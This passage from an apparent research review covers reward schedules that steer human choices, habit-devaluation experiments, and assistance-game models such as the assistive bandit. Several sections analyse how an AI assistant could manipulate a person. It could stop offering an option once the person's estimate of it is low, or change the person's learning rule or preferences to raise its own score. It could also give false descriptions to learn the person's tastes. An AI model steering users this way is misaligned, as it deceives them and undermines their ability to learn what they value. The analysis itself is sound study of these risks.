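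The organizers' summary, which favors models over intuition, must refer to the fixed schedules, because the largest bias in the contest came from a responsive program that its designers had based on intuition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this program, RaCaS, whose two versions produced an average bias of 69.8 percent. The differences reported in that paper imply that the best fixed schedule reached about 65 percent. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers says their own intuitive fixed schedule reached roughly 64 percent, not significantly different from the best one. The contest is therefore weaker evidence for models over intuition than the summary suggests. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which learned its tactics from a network, did about as well as RaCaS, which two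 researchers wrote by hand around an idea about patterns.

That idea was that people enjoy working out a pattern. RaCaS rewarded every second press of the target in the first 11 trials, then every third press, then every fourth, then every fifth, before rewarding presses more often again. If the person tried the other button, the pattern stopped until they came back. Except for leftover rewards that had to be used up at the end, RaCaS put rewards on the other button only on trials when the target was also due to give one, because someone following the pattern was least likely to look elsewhere on those trials.

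### What changed in these people

In the two-button experiments, people got a cent per reward throughout, and nothing in the schedules changed how much they valued a cent. The simplest reading is that their value estimates, q, changed because they had seen an unrepresentative sample of what the buttons could do, as Ruth had with the tea. Given that sample, they were right to prefer the target.

The figures for RaCaS fit this reading, although the difference in reward rates was small for a preference of more than two to one. People earned about 25 rewards each, roughly three quarters of them from the target. That is about 19 rewards in 70 presses of the target (27 percent) and 6 or 7 in 30 presses of the other button (21 percent). The difference must have looked larger for most of the session, because RaCaS left many of the other button's rewards to the final trials, by which time most people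 had stopped checking that button.

But reward schedules may not work only by changing value estimates. Two of the four components in CATIE's name, inertia and exploration, describe how readily a person repeats a choice or tries something else. In the terms used here, they belong to the policy, φ. If people tend to repeat their choices, a few early rewards can get them to choose the target, and inertia can help keep them choosing it. CATIE was a better guide than Q-learning, which is some evidence for this, though comparing whole models can't show how much each component contributed.

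Shani-Narkiss and colleagues favor another explanation, that people value regularity for its own sake. If this is right, θ already included more than money, and the target offered people something they already liked. Their preference for the target would be a derived preference resting on a *true* belief, since the target really was the more regular button. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they can't tell whether people liked being able to predict the rewards, liked feeling in control or merely disliked uncertainty.

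They also argue that people gave up money to keep the pattern going. People under RaCaS earned no more than they would have by pressing at random, and those who split their choices fairly evenly earned more than the rest, 28 rewards against 24.6. But nobody could see the rewards they were missing, so someone who cared only about money would also have stayed with the target if it had been more rewarding so far. To show that people will give up money for regularity, an experimenter would have to tell them that the regular button pays less and see whether they still choose it.

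In the trust game, too, an investor may send more after a generous repayment for more than one reason. The investor may expect to get more back, and may also have come to like the partner and want it to do well, which would be a change in θ.

Neither research team reports asking people how much they thought each button paid or whether they had come to like one. Nor do they report telling anyone that the totals were equal to see whether the preference survived, or bringing people back a week later. The 70 percent figures therefore show that the schedules changed what people chose, but we can only infer whether they also changed people's beliefs or preferences.

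### Making the reward worthless

One of these gaps has a standard test, which Adams and Dickinson developed for rats and de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with nausea, and returns the rat to the lever to see whether it still presses.

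If the rat presses in order to get pellets, its reason for pressing has gone. We can write the value of an action a as

value(a) = Σ P(o | a) θ(o)

where P(o | a) is how likely the animal thinks it is that the action will lead to outcome o. When θ(pellet) falls, so does the value of pressing, before the rat has pressed even once more. Psychologists call this kind of behavior *goal-directed*. In a *habit*, the sight of the lever sets off the press directly, and a fall in θ(pellet) makes no difference. Rats with moderate training cut back, while rats with a great deal of training go on pressing.

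The lever delivers no pellets during the test because the experimenter wants to see how the rat acts on what it already knows. If pellets still came, the rat could learn from experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and even habitual pressing would fade.

Ruth, as described so far, would fail this test. She keeps one number per drink and changes it only after drinking. If a medicine ruined the taste of tea for her overnight, she would still order tea the next morning because her stored estimate would still favor it. So when a behavior continues after its reward has lost its value, the test doesn't show whether the learner is relying on an old estimate or acting without consulting one.

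It also can't identify a new liking. Someone who had come to enjoy pressing the left button for itself would keep pressing after the reward lost its value, and so would appear to be acting out of habit. This is plausible because some kinds of training do change how much people like things.

### Habits that failed to form

Given what happens with rats, one might expect a long enough reward schedule to leave people with a habit. One experiment from 2009, by Tricomi and colleagues, found this in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. Those who trained for three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while those who trained for one day cut back. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times:

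| What people did | People | Less training | More training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | removing the threat of shock on one side |
| Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | taking out one earpiece |
| Pressed keys for coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | announcing that some coins now cost points |
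| Pressed keys for snacks, New York | 64 | one day | three days | eating one snack until it lost its appeal |
| Pressed keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | one day | three days | the same |

None of the five experiments showed that more training made people less flexible. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74 percent on the harmless side and by 2 percent on the other side, with no significant difference between the groups. In the New York experiment, the three-day group had pressed the keys an average of 8,642 times and the one-day group 1,897 times, but both groups still pressed less for the snack they no longer wanted.

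Two later teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of training. But when they sorted people by how much they had adjusted, they found that most people in both groups had barely adjusted. They concluded that the task produces habits within one day, so two further days make no difference.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, dispute this, arguing that someone who is full may still want to earn snacks for later, in which case pressing for them is goal-directed. They replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that stood for money, and after training told participants that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. The amount of training again made no significant difference to how much people adjusted. Of the 107 participants, 71 fell into the group that clearly adjusted,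 and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. The 71 included 40 of the 52 people with long training but only 31 of the 55 with short training, which is the reverse of what a theory of habit predicts.

The people who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same tendency when they reanalyzed the two earlier teams' data. The correlations are modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so this explains only some of the persistence. But an observer who wrongly assumes that a person's θ has changed can easily mistake someone who still wants the snack for someone acting out of habit.

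*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) found a similar result with a different test. Pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. After the switch, people with three days of training cut back on pressing as much as people with less training. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also found no effect of repetition on habitual responding, although people reported that their responses felt more automatic.

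People may still form habits but override them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people showed habitual responses when they had to answer very quickly, and goal-directed ones when they had more time. Habits may also take weeks or months of repetition to show up in these tests.

This makes habit an unlikely explanation for the two-button experiments. People who had pressed a key thousands of times changed their behavior when the reward lost its value, so a hundred or so presses should not have created a habit. If participants had been told that each reward from the target button now cost them a cent, most would probably have stopped pressing it. That would mean their preference was largely derived. Nobody has run this test on them, and the current task wouldn't allow it because both buttons give the same smiley face. Each button would need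 its own kind of token so that the experimenter could devalue only one.

Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because a person who had grown slightly fond of the target might still give it up to avoid losing a cent.

### When a schedule changes how fast people learn

Besides steering the evidence people see, a reward schedule can affect their learning rate, because people adjust it to how changeable their surroundings seem. Timothy Behrens and colleagues showed this in 2007 with people who chose repeatedly between two options. In one long stretch the same option stayed better, and in another the better option kept switching. The learning rate that best fitted people's choices was higher during the stretch with switching.

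This is a sensible way to learn. Suppose the true quality of the canteen's tea drifts from day to day by random amounts with variance v, and individual cups vary around the true quality with variance s. In the long run, the learning rate α that tracks the quality best satisfies

α² / (1 − α) = v / s

Ruth's rate of 0.5 is best when v is half of s. A rate of 0.1 is best when v is a ninetieth of s, because the tea then hardly drifts and a bad cup probably reflects ordinary variation between cups. The best rate is higher when the tea drifts faster or varies less from cup to cup.

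Someone who wanted to turn Ruth against tea could use this. Suppose her estimates have settled at 0.8 for tea and 0.6 for coffee. At a learning rate of 0.1, one spoiled cup lowers her estimate for tea to 0.72, and she switches to coffee only after three in a row. If a few weeks of erratic service have raised her learning rate to 0.5, one spoiled cup lowers the estimate to 0.4, and she switches. The erratic weeks need not have lowered her average estimate of tea.

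Whether this counts as altering the rule depends on what L includes. If L is the formula with a particular learning rate, the erratic weeks replaced it with another. But L stayed the same if it also includes the way Ruth works out how changeable the canteen is and sets her rate to match, because the assistant only gave her different evidence. Her behavior elsewhere and afterwards can help decide between these descriptions. If she returns to a rate of 0.1 once the canteen has been steady for a while, and never started overreacting to anything else, it is simpler to say that her rule stayed the same. If she now overreacts to one late train, or still overreacts to the canteen long after it has settled down, something in the rule has changed.

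The two-button experiments can't rule out an effect of this kind. The adversary rewarded choices of the target button in bursts and then less often, which may have changed how much weight people gave to each new result. The stand-in network would not reveal this change, because its internal state can reflect a shift in learning rate as easily as a shift in value estimates, and the adversary uses that state to steer choices without separating the two. An experimenter could test for the change by giving everyone a new pair of buttons after the session, on an ordinary reward schedule, and measuring how quickly the people who had faced the adversary responded when the better button changed.

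## Assisting a person who is still learning what they like

The adversary in the two-button task had a target of its own. An assistant is supposed to aim at what the person would enjoy, θ, which it has to infer from the person's behavior. How it should infer θ depends on whether the person already knows θ.

### When the person already knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes assistance as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behavior.) The reward depends on a fixed parameter θ that only the human observes. The robot tries to maximize the human's reward, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to fetch them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

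A person with such a robot has a reason to act differently than they would alone. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if the robot takes two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference, it makes 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each and the robot infers that they hardly care which they get, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. So the person does best to make one of each, giving up 0.04 to teach the robot.

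Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what can go wrong if a robot assumes that a person chooses moves as if working alone. The two take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the next block must go at the side for shape A, but can go equally well at the side or on top for shape B. If the robot's initial probability that the person wants A is b, a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). An initial probability of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, so the robot completes shape B. It also completes B if the person puts the block on top, so the person cannot get shape A either way. A robot that expects people to choose moves partly to communicate would infer from the side block that the person wants A.

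Later work has made these games easier to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an exponentially faster method that relies on the human having full information. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach from around ten possible goals to about 10⁴⁰⁰. The robot still needs to know how the person's actions relate to θ, a weakness that Stuart Armstrong and others have criticized.

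### When the person is still finding out

Ruth can't teach the assistant how much she likes the office tea, because she doesn't know. This is the situation that Chan and colleagues model in the assistive bandit. (A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice between options with unknown rewards.) Nature sets θ at the start. Each round then goes like this:

1. Ruth asks for a drink, h, based on the drinks she has had and how much she enjoyed them.
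2. The assistant sees her request and brings a drink, a, which may be a different one. It knows all her past requests and all the drinks it brought, but not how much she enjoyed any of them.
3. Ruth sees which drink she got, drinks it and receives the reward r.

The usual measure of success is *regret*, the total reward lost by not having the best option every time:

R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ_a)

Here μ_a is the average reward of the drink the assistant brought, and μ* is the average reward of the best drink. Ruth's requests affect regret only by influencing which drink the assistant brings.

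A person who knows what they like, and only sometimes asks for the wrong thing, is easy to help. The assistant can bring whatever they have requested most often. Suppose tea is better than coffee by 0.2 and the person asks for tea 70 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues prove a bound that limits the total expected regret in this case to 2.4, equivalent to bringing coffee instead of tea twelve times, however long the arrangement lasts. Helping someone who is still learning leads to more regret. On some bandit problems, even a decision-maker who sees every reward must accept regret that grows with the logarithm of time, and the assistant sees less than that.

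Still, the assistant can help Ruth find the best drink if she is *noisily greedy*, meaning that she asks most often for the drink with the highest average so far. The assistant brings each drink on a schedule that becomes less frequent but never ends, and on all other days it brings the drink she has requested most often. For example, it could bring tea on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and coffee on the day after each of these. This schedule takes up only about 2 percent of the first 10,000 days, but Ruth keeps sampling both drinks, so her averages approach the true values. Her requests then settle on the better drink, and regret per day falls toward zero. The assistant only has to count her requests and never learns how a cup tasted to her.

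### Mistaking a learner for someone who knows

Without the schedule, an assistant that counts requests can leave both itself and the person stuck on the worse option. Chan and colleagues prove this for two options, one with a known value and one without. Suppose Ruth knows that coffee is always worth 0.6 to her. Tea is worth 0.8 when it is good, but one cup in ten is spoiled and worth 0, so its average is 0.72. Ruth doesn't know tea's average. She asks for tea first, then for whichever drink has the higher average so far. The assistant brings the drink she has requested most often or, if there is a tie, the one she requested more recently.

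- On day 1 she asks for tea and gets it, but the milk is off. Her average for tea is 0.
- On day 2 she asks for coffee. Each drink now has one request, so the assistant brings coffee.
- On day 3 she asks for coffee again, and coffee leads by two requests to one.

After that, her average for tea stays at 0 because she gets no more tea, so she keeps asking for coffee, and each request adds to coffee's lead. There is at least a one-in-ten chance of this happening, and she loses 0.12 a day when it does, so the long-run expected regret is at least 0.012 a day.

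This Ruth would have got stuck even without an assistant. Suppose instead that she is more curious and chooses at random one day in ten, so that she asks for tea about one day in twenty even when coffee looks better. On her own, three good teas would bring her average for tea level with coffee, and a fourth would put it ahead. If all four were good, she would be back to tea after about eighty working days. But the assistant assumes that she already knows what she likes, so it treats these experiments as slips and brings coffee, and she never gets the four cups of tea.

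The thinning schedule can lead even the incurious Ruth to switch to tea. She gets tea on days 4, 9, 16 and 25. If all four cups are good, she starts asking for tea on day 26, and by day 49 tea has overtaken coffee in the count.

### Requests that reveal the last reward

A learner who does poorly alone can be the easiest to assist. A *win-stay-lose-shift* learner asks for the same drink again if the last cup was good and switches if it was bad. Suppose each cup is either good or bad, and Ruth finds 90 percent of teas and 60 percent of coffees good. On her own, she switches from tea to coffee after one cup of tea in ten and switches back after four cups of coffee in ten, so she will always choose coffee on about a fifth of mornings.

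However, the assistant can learn everything it needs to know from her requests. After a cup of tea, she asks for tea again if it was good and for coffee if it was bad. The assistant can therefore work out every reward and use the best available bandit strategy, as though it had tasted the drinks itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as an optimal learner who sees every reward. But the assistant must not take the requests literally, and should often bring Ruth another tea when she asks for coffee after one bad cup.

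They also prove a limit on how well any assistant can do. Let N be the number of options, j* the best one, and f(t) an upper limit on the probability that the assistant brings a worse one at time t. Then

I(j*; h₁, …, h_t) ≥ (1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1

The left side, the *mutual information*, is the number of bits the requests so far reveal about which option is best. With 16 drinks and an error limit of 5 percent, they must reveal at least 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8 bits. With two drinks, the right side is never above zero, so the bound is trivial. Someone who asks for the same drink every day whatever happens reveals nothing. Ruth's requests can't reveal more than she has found out, so the assistant has to let her try enough drinks.

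A recommender that sees only a user's choices can be slow to learn what she likes. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, study a user who rejects an item only if another is clearly better, judging by what she has tried. The recommender sees whether she accepts each item but not how much she enjoys it. It learns little from an acceptance, because she accepts anything that might still turn out to be the best. To find the best item with an error probability of δ, it needs on the order of 1/δ recommendations. If it could see her enjoyment, on the order of log(1/δ) would be enough. Reducing the error probability from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand therefore takes a hundred times as many recommendations when it sees only her choices, but only twice as many when it sees her enjoyment.

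### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested their theory on simulated learners choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Each option had its own fixed probability of giving a reward of 1. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner, and then paired the networks with learners they had not trained on. The table shows how much each assistant added to the learner's total reward, compared with no assistance:

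| Learner | Assistant trained on this learner | Assistant trained on an ε-greedy learner | Assistant trained on a person who already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy: best average so far, or a random option one time in ten | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
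| Upper credible limit: favors options that might be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: close to optimal without help | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The assistant that assumed the person already knew what they liked did harm in four of the five cases, most of all to the ε-greedy learner, which behaves like the curious Ruth. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse even with the assistant trained for it. That assistant could have avoided the loss by passing on every request unchanged, so the loss reflects imperfect training. Across a larger set of learners, those whose first five requests revealed more about the best option tended to have lower regret with assistance (correlation −0.82).

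In another version, the assistant chose each round between picking an option itself and letting the learner pick. An assistant trained to expect a learner first tried the options evenly to give the learner a good sample, then watched what the learner chose and stuck with that choice. An assistant trained to expect someone who already knew what they liked skipped the even sampling.

All these learners were programs, and real people may follow none of these rules. In Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues' snack experiment, healthy participants were less likely to press the same key again after a reward. With people like them, an assistant that expected win-stay-lose-shift would tend to mistake wins for losses.

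### Fixed tastes, changing estimates

Chan and colleagues introduce their model by observing that our preferences "change with experience and time". In the mathematics, though, θ stays fixed and only Ruth's estimates and requests change, so the preferences that change are derived ones. The paper gives the example of a robot that shows someone a better way to arrange their desk. According to the model, the person would have enjoyed that arrangement all along. Economists who study preference discovery examine whether people do have tastes that exist before they discover them.

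The assistant's evidence is about q. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study an observer who sees a learner's choices but not its rewards. They argue that without additional information, the observer can recover only the learner's beliefs about the rewards. The observer can recover these only as differences between options, and only while the learner is still exploring. Suppose Ruth chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 10. If she orders coffee 90 percent of the time, her estimate for coffee is 0.22 higher than her estimate for tea. If she orders it 99.9 percent of the time, the difference is 0.69, and at 99.99 percent it is 0.92. An observer would need thousands of orders to tell the last two apart. When Ruth is stuck on coffee, even a perfect reading of her estimates would show only her false belief that tea is worse.

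The assistant in the model can get from q to θ by giving Ruth more cups until her estimates are accurate, but only if drinking them doesn't change her tastes. Suppose that a year of coffee raises her enjoyment of it from 0.6 to 0.75, while tea stays at 0.72. If the assistant locked her into coffee, its regret is still 0.12 a day by her old tastes, but zero by her new ones, because coffee is now the drink she enjoys most. It would have corrected its mistake by changing her tastes, and her requests would look the same as if it had not. The model can't settle which tastes to use because it is defined for only one set.

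### An assistant with another goal

Under the protocol, the assistant need not share Ruth's goal. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020) analyzes an attacker in the assistant's position, who can replace the option a learner chose with another. The attacker wants the learner to choose a target option very often, while making as few replacements as possible. If the attacker knows how good each option is, it can substitute the worst one whenever the learner chooses anything but the target. The learner then blames the option it chose, as Ruth would blame tea if she ordered it and was unknowingly served a worse drink.

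This trick fails in the assistive bandit because Ruth sees which drink she got. An assistant that wanted her to drink coffee could still bring her tea until her requests showed that she rated tea below coffee, and then bring only coffee, whatever she asked for. The well-meaning assistant that mistook her experiments for slips did the same. If one tea in ten is spoiled, there is a one-in-three chance that her average for tea will fall below coffee's 0.6 at some point. The assistant never lies to her about a drink, and each tea is a fair sample, but it biases her estimate of tea by stopping when that estimate is low.

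In the other two thirds of cases, she keeps asking for tea. The assistant can bring coffee anyway, but then it controls only what she drinks. She still expects tea to be better and can see that she isn't getting it.

A steerer can also pay people instead of overriding them. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) study a "principal" who offers payments for certain choices to an agent still learning its own rewards, as a healthcare provider might pay patients to take their medicine. The principal sees only the agent's choices and wants to maximize its own reward minus the payments. Dogan and colleagues prove that the principal can estimate the agent's rewards from the record of payments and choices, and that the principal's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This holds for many kinds of learner if the learner's mistakes are rare enough. The payments change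 what the agent gets for each choice but not its underlying rewards. Inferring a learner's rewards from choices alone is therefore as useful to a self-interested steerer as to a helper.

### Making people easy to read

Chan and colleagues treat the person's learning rule as fixed. Their results suggest that an assistant that could choose the rule, and cared only about how well the pair did, would turn Ruth into a win-stay-lose-shift learner. With the assistant, that learner had a regret of 3.5, compared with about 3.9, going by the table, for the near-optimal Gittins learner. Alone, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of about 7.2, compared with 3.2 for the Gittins learner. On a day when the assistant broke down, Ruth would therefore do more than twice as badly as a Gittins learner.

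This is an inference from their figures, and the difference between 3.5 and 3.9 is partly due to imperfect training. With perfect assistants, the two learners would do about equally well. Even then, the assistant's objective would not favor the learner who can manage alone, because it gives no weight to how she does without the assistant. An assistant designed to sell coffee would have a stronger incentive to make her readable, since it could infer from her requests exactly when to stop bringing tea. In either case, the assistant would change her learning rule, L, while her tastes stayed the same.

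A related incentive arises even when people know what they want. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask when an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would limit or distort what the person sees. In one example, a person picks one of two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for them between a machine like these and one built for graphics chips, and it doesn't know which they prefer. So it makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and watches which one they pick. The false description lets the assistant learn the preference that matters more. This incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer.

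The assistant may also withhold details to make a choice easier. Suppose that one of two commands is useless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The person can learn which command is better and by how much from a full manual, or only which is better from a summary. A person who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gets 3.86 on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary, because with the manual they often choose wrongly when the difference is small. Emmons and colleagues point out that people who know the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, so withholding details leaves them less certain but doesn't mislead them. Users of a real assistant would seldom know its policy that well.

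### Preferences that change from round to round

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the person's preferences vary from round to round. In each round the person observes their current preference, θₜ, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward that depends on θₜ. Unlike in the assistive bandit, the person always knows what they currently want and the assistant sees the reward, but the two still have to learn how to understand each other.

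Their algorithms, published in July 2026, are the first efficient ones with proven guarantees for repeated games of this kind. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Over T rounds, the pair's shortfall from this benchmark grows no faster than about T^(3/4), or about T^(1/2) if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants, this limits the average shortfall over 10,000 rounds to 0.1 per round without a code and 0.01 with one. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 percent unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal.

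These guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round, so preferences may change, but not in response to anything the person or the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without this restriction, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Their proof works roughly as follows. Suppose Ruth wants tea, coffee or juice each day but has only two buttons to press, and the pair scores a point whenever the assistant brings what she wants. For any sequence of days, a fixed code chosen in hindsight, with one button for each of the two drinks she wanted most often, would have been right at least two thirds of the time. But on any given day, each button can make at most one drink more than 50 percent likely, so at least one of the three drinks has no more than a 50 percent chance of arriving whichever button she presses. If she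 wants such a drink every day, the pair averages at most half a point a day. That is at least a sixth of a point a day less than the fixed code, however long they play.

The proof assumes an opponent who knows the pair's habits and picks the most awkward wish every day. Ruth's taste for coffee might grow because she drinks a lot of it, but nobody is choosing her tastes to defeat her assistant. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might respond, but it doesn't show how well an assistant could do when they respond in ordinary ways.

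An assistant might also benefit from being able to change the person's preferences, because this measure scores each round by what the person wants in that round. If the assistant could get Ruth to stop wanting juice, two buttons would be enough, and the pair could score a point every day.

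## Controlling what a person gets to try

In the assistive bandit, Ruth gets one drink at a time, so she always knows which drink she enjoyed. But many goods come in combinations. A film has several actors, and a subscription covers dozens of services. Someone who enjoys the whole still has to work out how much each part contributed. Whoever chooses the combinations can therefore limit what people learn about their own tastes, even if those people try everything on offer.

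Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them, and a provider who decides what she gets each day. With two goods, her enjoyment is

r = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + noise

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts she gets and θ₁ and θ₂ are what one unit of each good is worth to her. She remembers every serving and forms her estimates, q₁ and q₂, by least-squares regression, which finds the values that best fit the whole record. This is a much better learning rule than the one Ruth used for tea, so if she fails to learn, the fault lies in the evidence.

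### Coffee with a biscuit

Suppose the office assistant brings a biscuit with every coffee. Ruth gets 10 points of enjoyment from the pair, 5 from each, but she starts out believing that coffee is worth 9 and a biscuit 1. She expects 10 points and gets 10, so she has no reason to change her mind. Tastes of (5, 5) and (9, 1) fit her experience equally well, no matter how many servings she has.

The mistake is harmless as long as the two come together. But if a kiosk offers her a plain coffee or a tea worth 7 points, she will choose the coffee, expecting 9, and get 5.

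She also begins to correct her estimates after that first plain coffee. How far she revises them depends on how much weight she gives her starting guesses. If each guess counts for as much as one serving, her estimates move to 7.7 for coffee and 2.3 for the biscuit. After six plain coffees, they are 6 and 4. She has still never eaten a biscuit on its own, but she is sure that the pair is worth 10, so she adds to the biscuit whatever she subtracts from coffee.

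Experience can even make an estimate worse. Suppose Ruth starts by valuing coffee at 7 and the biscuit at 1. The pair turns out 2 points better than she expects, and she can't tell how much of the difference comes from each. If she is equally unsure about both, she raises each by about 1 point, to roughly 8 and 2. She overrated coffee by 2 points before she tried the pair, and now she overrates it by about 3.

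The result is different if she already knows from long experience that coffee is worth 5. She then attributes the rest of the combination's value to the biscuit, and so learns what the biscuit is worth to her, which she might never have found out otherwise. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that Microsoft Office worked this way for people who bought it for Word and came to value Excel.

### What a hundred servings can show

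A matrix called Z summarizes what Ruth's history can teach her. If each good is either present or absent, the diagonal of Z counts how often each good has appeared, and the other entries count how often each pair has appeared together. The inverse of Z, called W, describes her uncertainty. Multiplied by the variance of the noise, its diagonal entries are the variances of her estimates, and its other entries are the covariances between them. When she gets a new serving x, she updates all her estimates at once:

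q_new = q + [Wx / (1 + xᵀWx)] × (r − expected r)

The last bracket is her surprise, and the fraction in front of it determines how she divides the surprise among the goods.

If the two goods have always come together, Z has no inverse, and the data cannot separate them. Otherwise, her precision depends on how often they came apart. Suppose the enjoyment of a serving varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and Ruth relies only on her experience. After 100 servings, the standard errors of her estimates are:

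| What the assistant served | Coffee | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs | cannot be estimated | cannot be estimated |
| 99 pairs, 1 plain coffee | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 90 pairs, 10 plain coffees | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 50 plain coffees, 50 biscuits alone | 0.14 | 0.14 |

If she has had the pair 99 times and plain coffee once, she knows no more about coffee than someone who has drunk a single cup, because she learned only about the pair from the other 99 servings.

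Della Lena and colleagues prove that her estimates converge on her true tastes exactly when evidence keeps accumulating about every possible combination of the goods, which means the smallest eigenvalue of Z must grow without limit. One plain coffee a year would be enough for her estimate to converge eventually, but after ten years it would rest on ten cups. If all servings are the same size, she learns fastest when each good is served alone and equally often. With n goods and t servings, the total squared error is then σ²n²/t, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

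A surprise can also change her opinion of goods she hasn't just had. In one of the paper's examples, four goods form a chain. Say Ruth has had coffee with a biscuit, a biscuit with juice, and juice with crisps, and each of the four once alone. If her next plain coffee is one point better than expected, her estimate for coffee rises by 0.38 and her estimate for the biscuit falls by 0.15, because she now credits coffee with more of the value of having the two together. Her estimate for juice then rises by 0.06, and her estimate for crisps falls by 0.03.

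Separating the goods doesn't solve every problem. If coffee and a biscuit are worth 4 points each alone but 10 together, Ruth has to try them separately and together to find out. And if the break itself is worth 2 points and she credits them to whatever she is served, a plain coffee worth 5 will seem worth 7 however often she drinks it.

### Keeping a mistake alive

A provider who knows both Ruth's tastes and her mistakes can choose servings that match her expectations on average. Suppose she expects 9 points from a coffee and 3 from a biscuit, when each actually gives her 5. One of each would disappoint her, since she would expect 12 points and get 10. But with two biscuits to every coffee, she expects 9 + 6 = 15 and gets 5 + 10 = 15, so her two errors cancel out and she corrects neither.

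Few providers know that much, but Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider who knows only Ruth's history can still slow her learning by repeating the combination that already dominates that history, which is coffee with a biscuit. The best single serving for speeding up her learning goes against the usual pattern, with more coffee than usual and less biscuit. They compare repeating the dominant combination to the "popularity bias" of recommendation systems, which tend to show people what is already widely consumed. A platform could therefore slow people's learning without intending to.

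A seller wants Ruth to learn the truth only if it is more profitable than her mistake. Say coffee and biscuits cost 1 point each to make, and the seller can choose what she tries today and what to sell her tomorrow. If she still believes tomorrow that coffee is worth 9, she will pay 9 for plain coffee, for a profit of 8. If she learns the truth about biscuits, she will pay 5 for one, for a profit of 4. The seller therefore earns more by serving coffee and biscuits together today and selling plain coffee tomorrow. If biscuits were really worth 10 to her, the profit from selling her one would be 9, and the seller would have a reason to help her find out. Della Lena and colleagues prove a general version of this for a monopolist that cares enough about later profits and a consumer whose enjoyment varies little. When the consumer's mistake changes which product the monopolist sells, the consumer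 generally loses more than the monopolist gains.

These results come from a model that assumes fixed tastes, not from an experiment on people. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) instead assumes that users' preferences move toward whatever the system recommends. In its model, an algorithm that concentrates on what already seems to work can polarize users. If a user sees mostly thrillers and comes to choose mostly thrillers, she may have a false belief about comedies, as in the first model, or her tastes may have changed, as in the second.

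### Fruits that people never tried

Even when nobody restricts their choices, people may stop exploring too soon. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, tested this with 646 people recruited online, who bought imaginary fruits for points that the researchers converted to money. Each of the ten fruits had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, different for each person. People started with a guess about each fruit's value, and the guess could be wrong by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Buying one unit revealed the fruit's true value. Each fruit was on sale in only a quarter or a half of the rounds, but people could always buy bread, which they knew was worth 65 points.

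| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Tried every fruit worth more than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Points in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |

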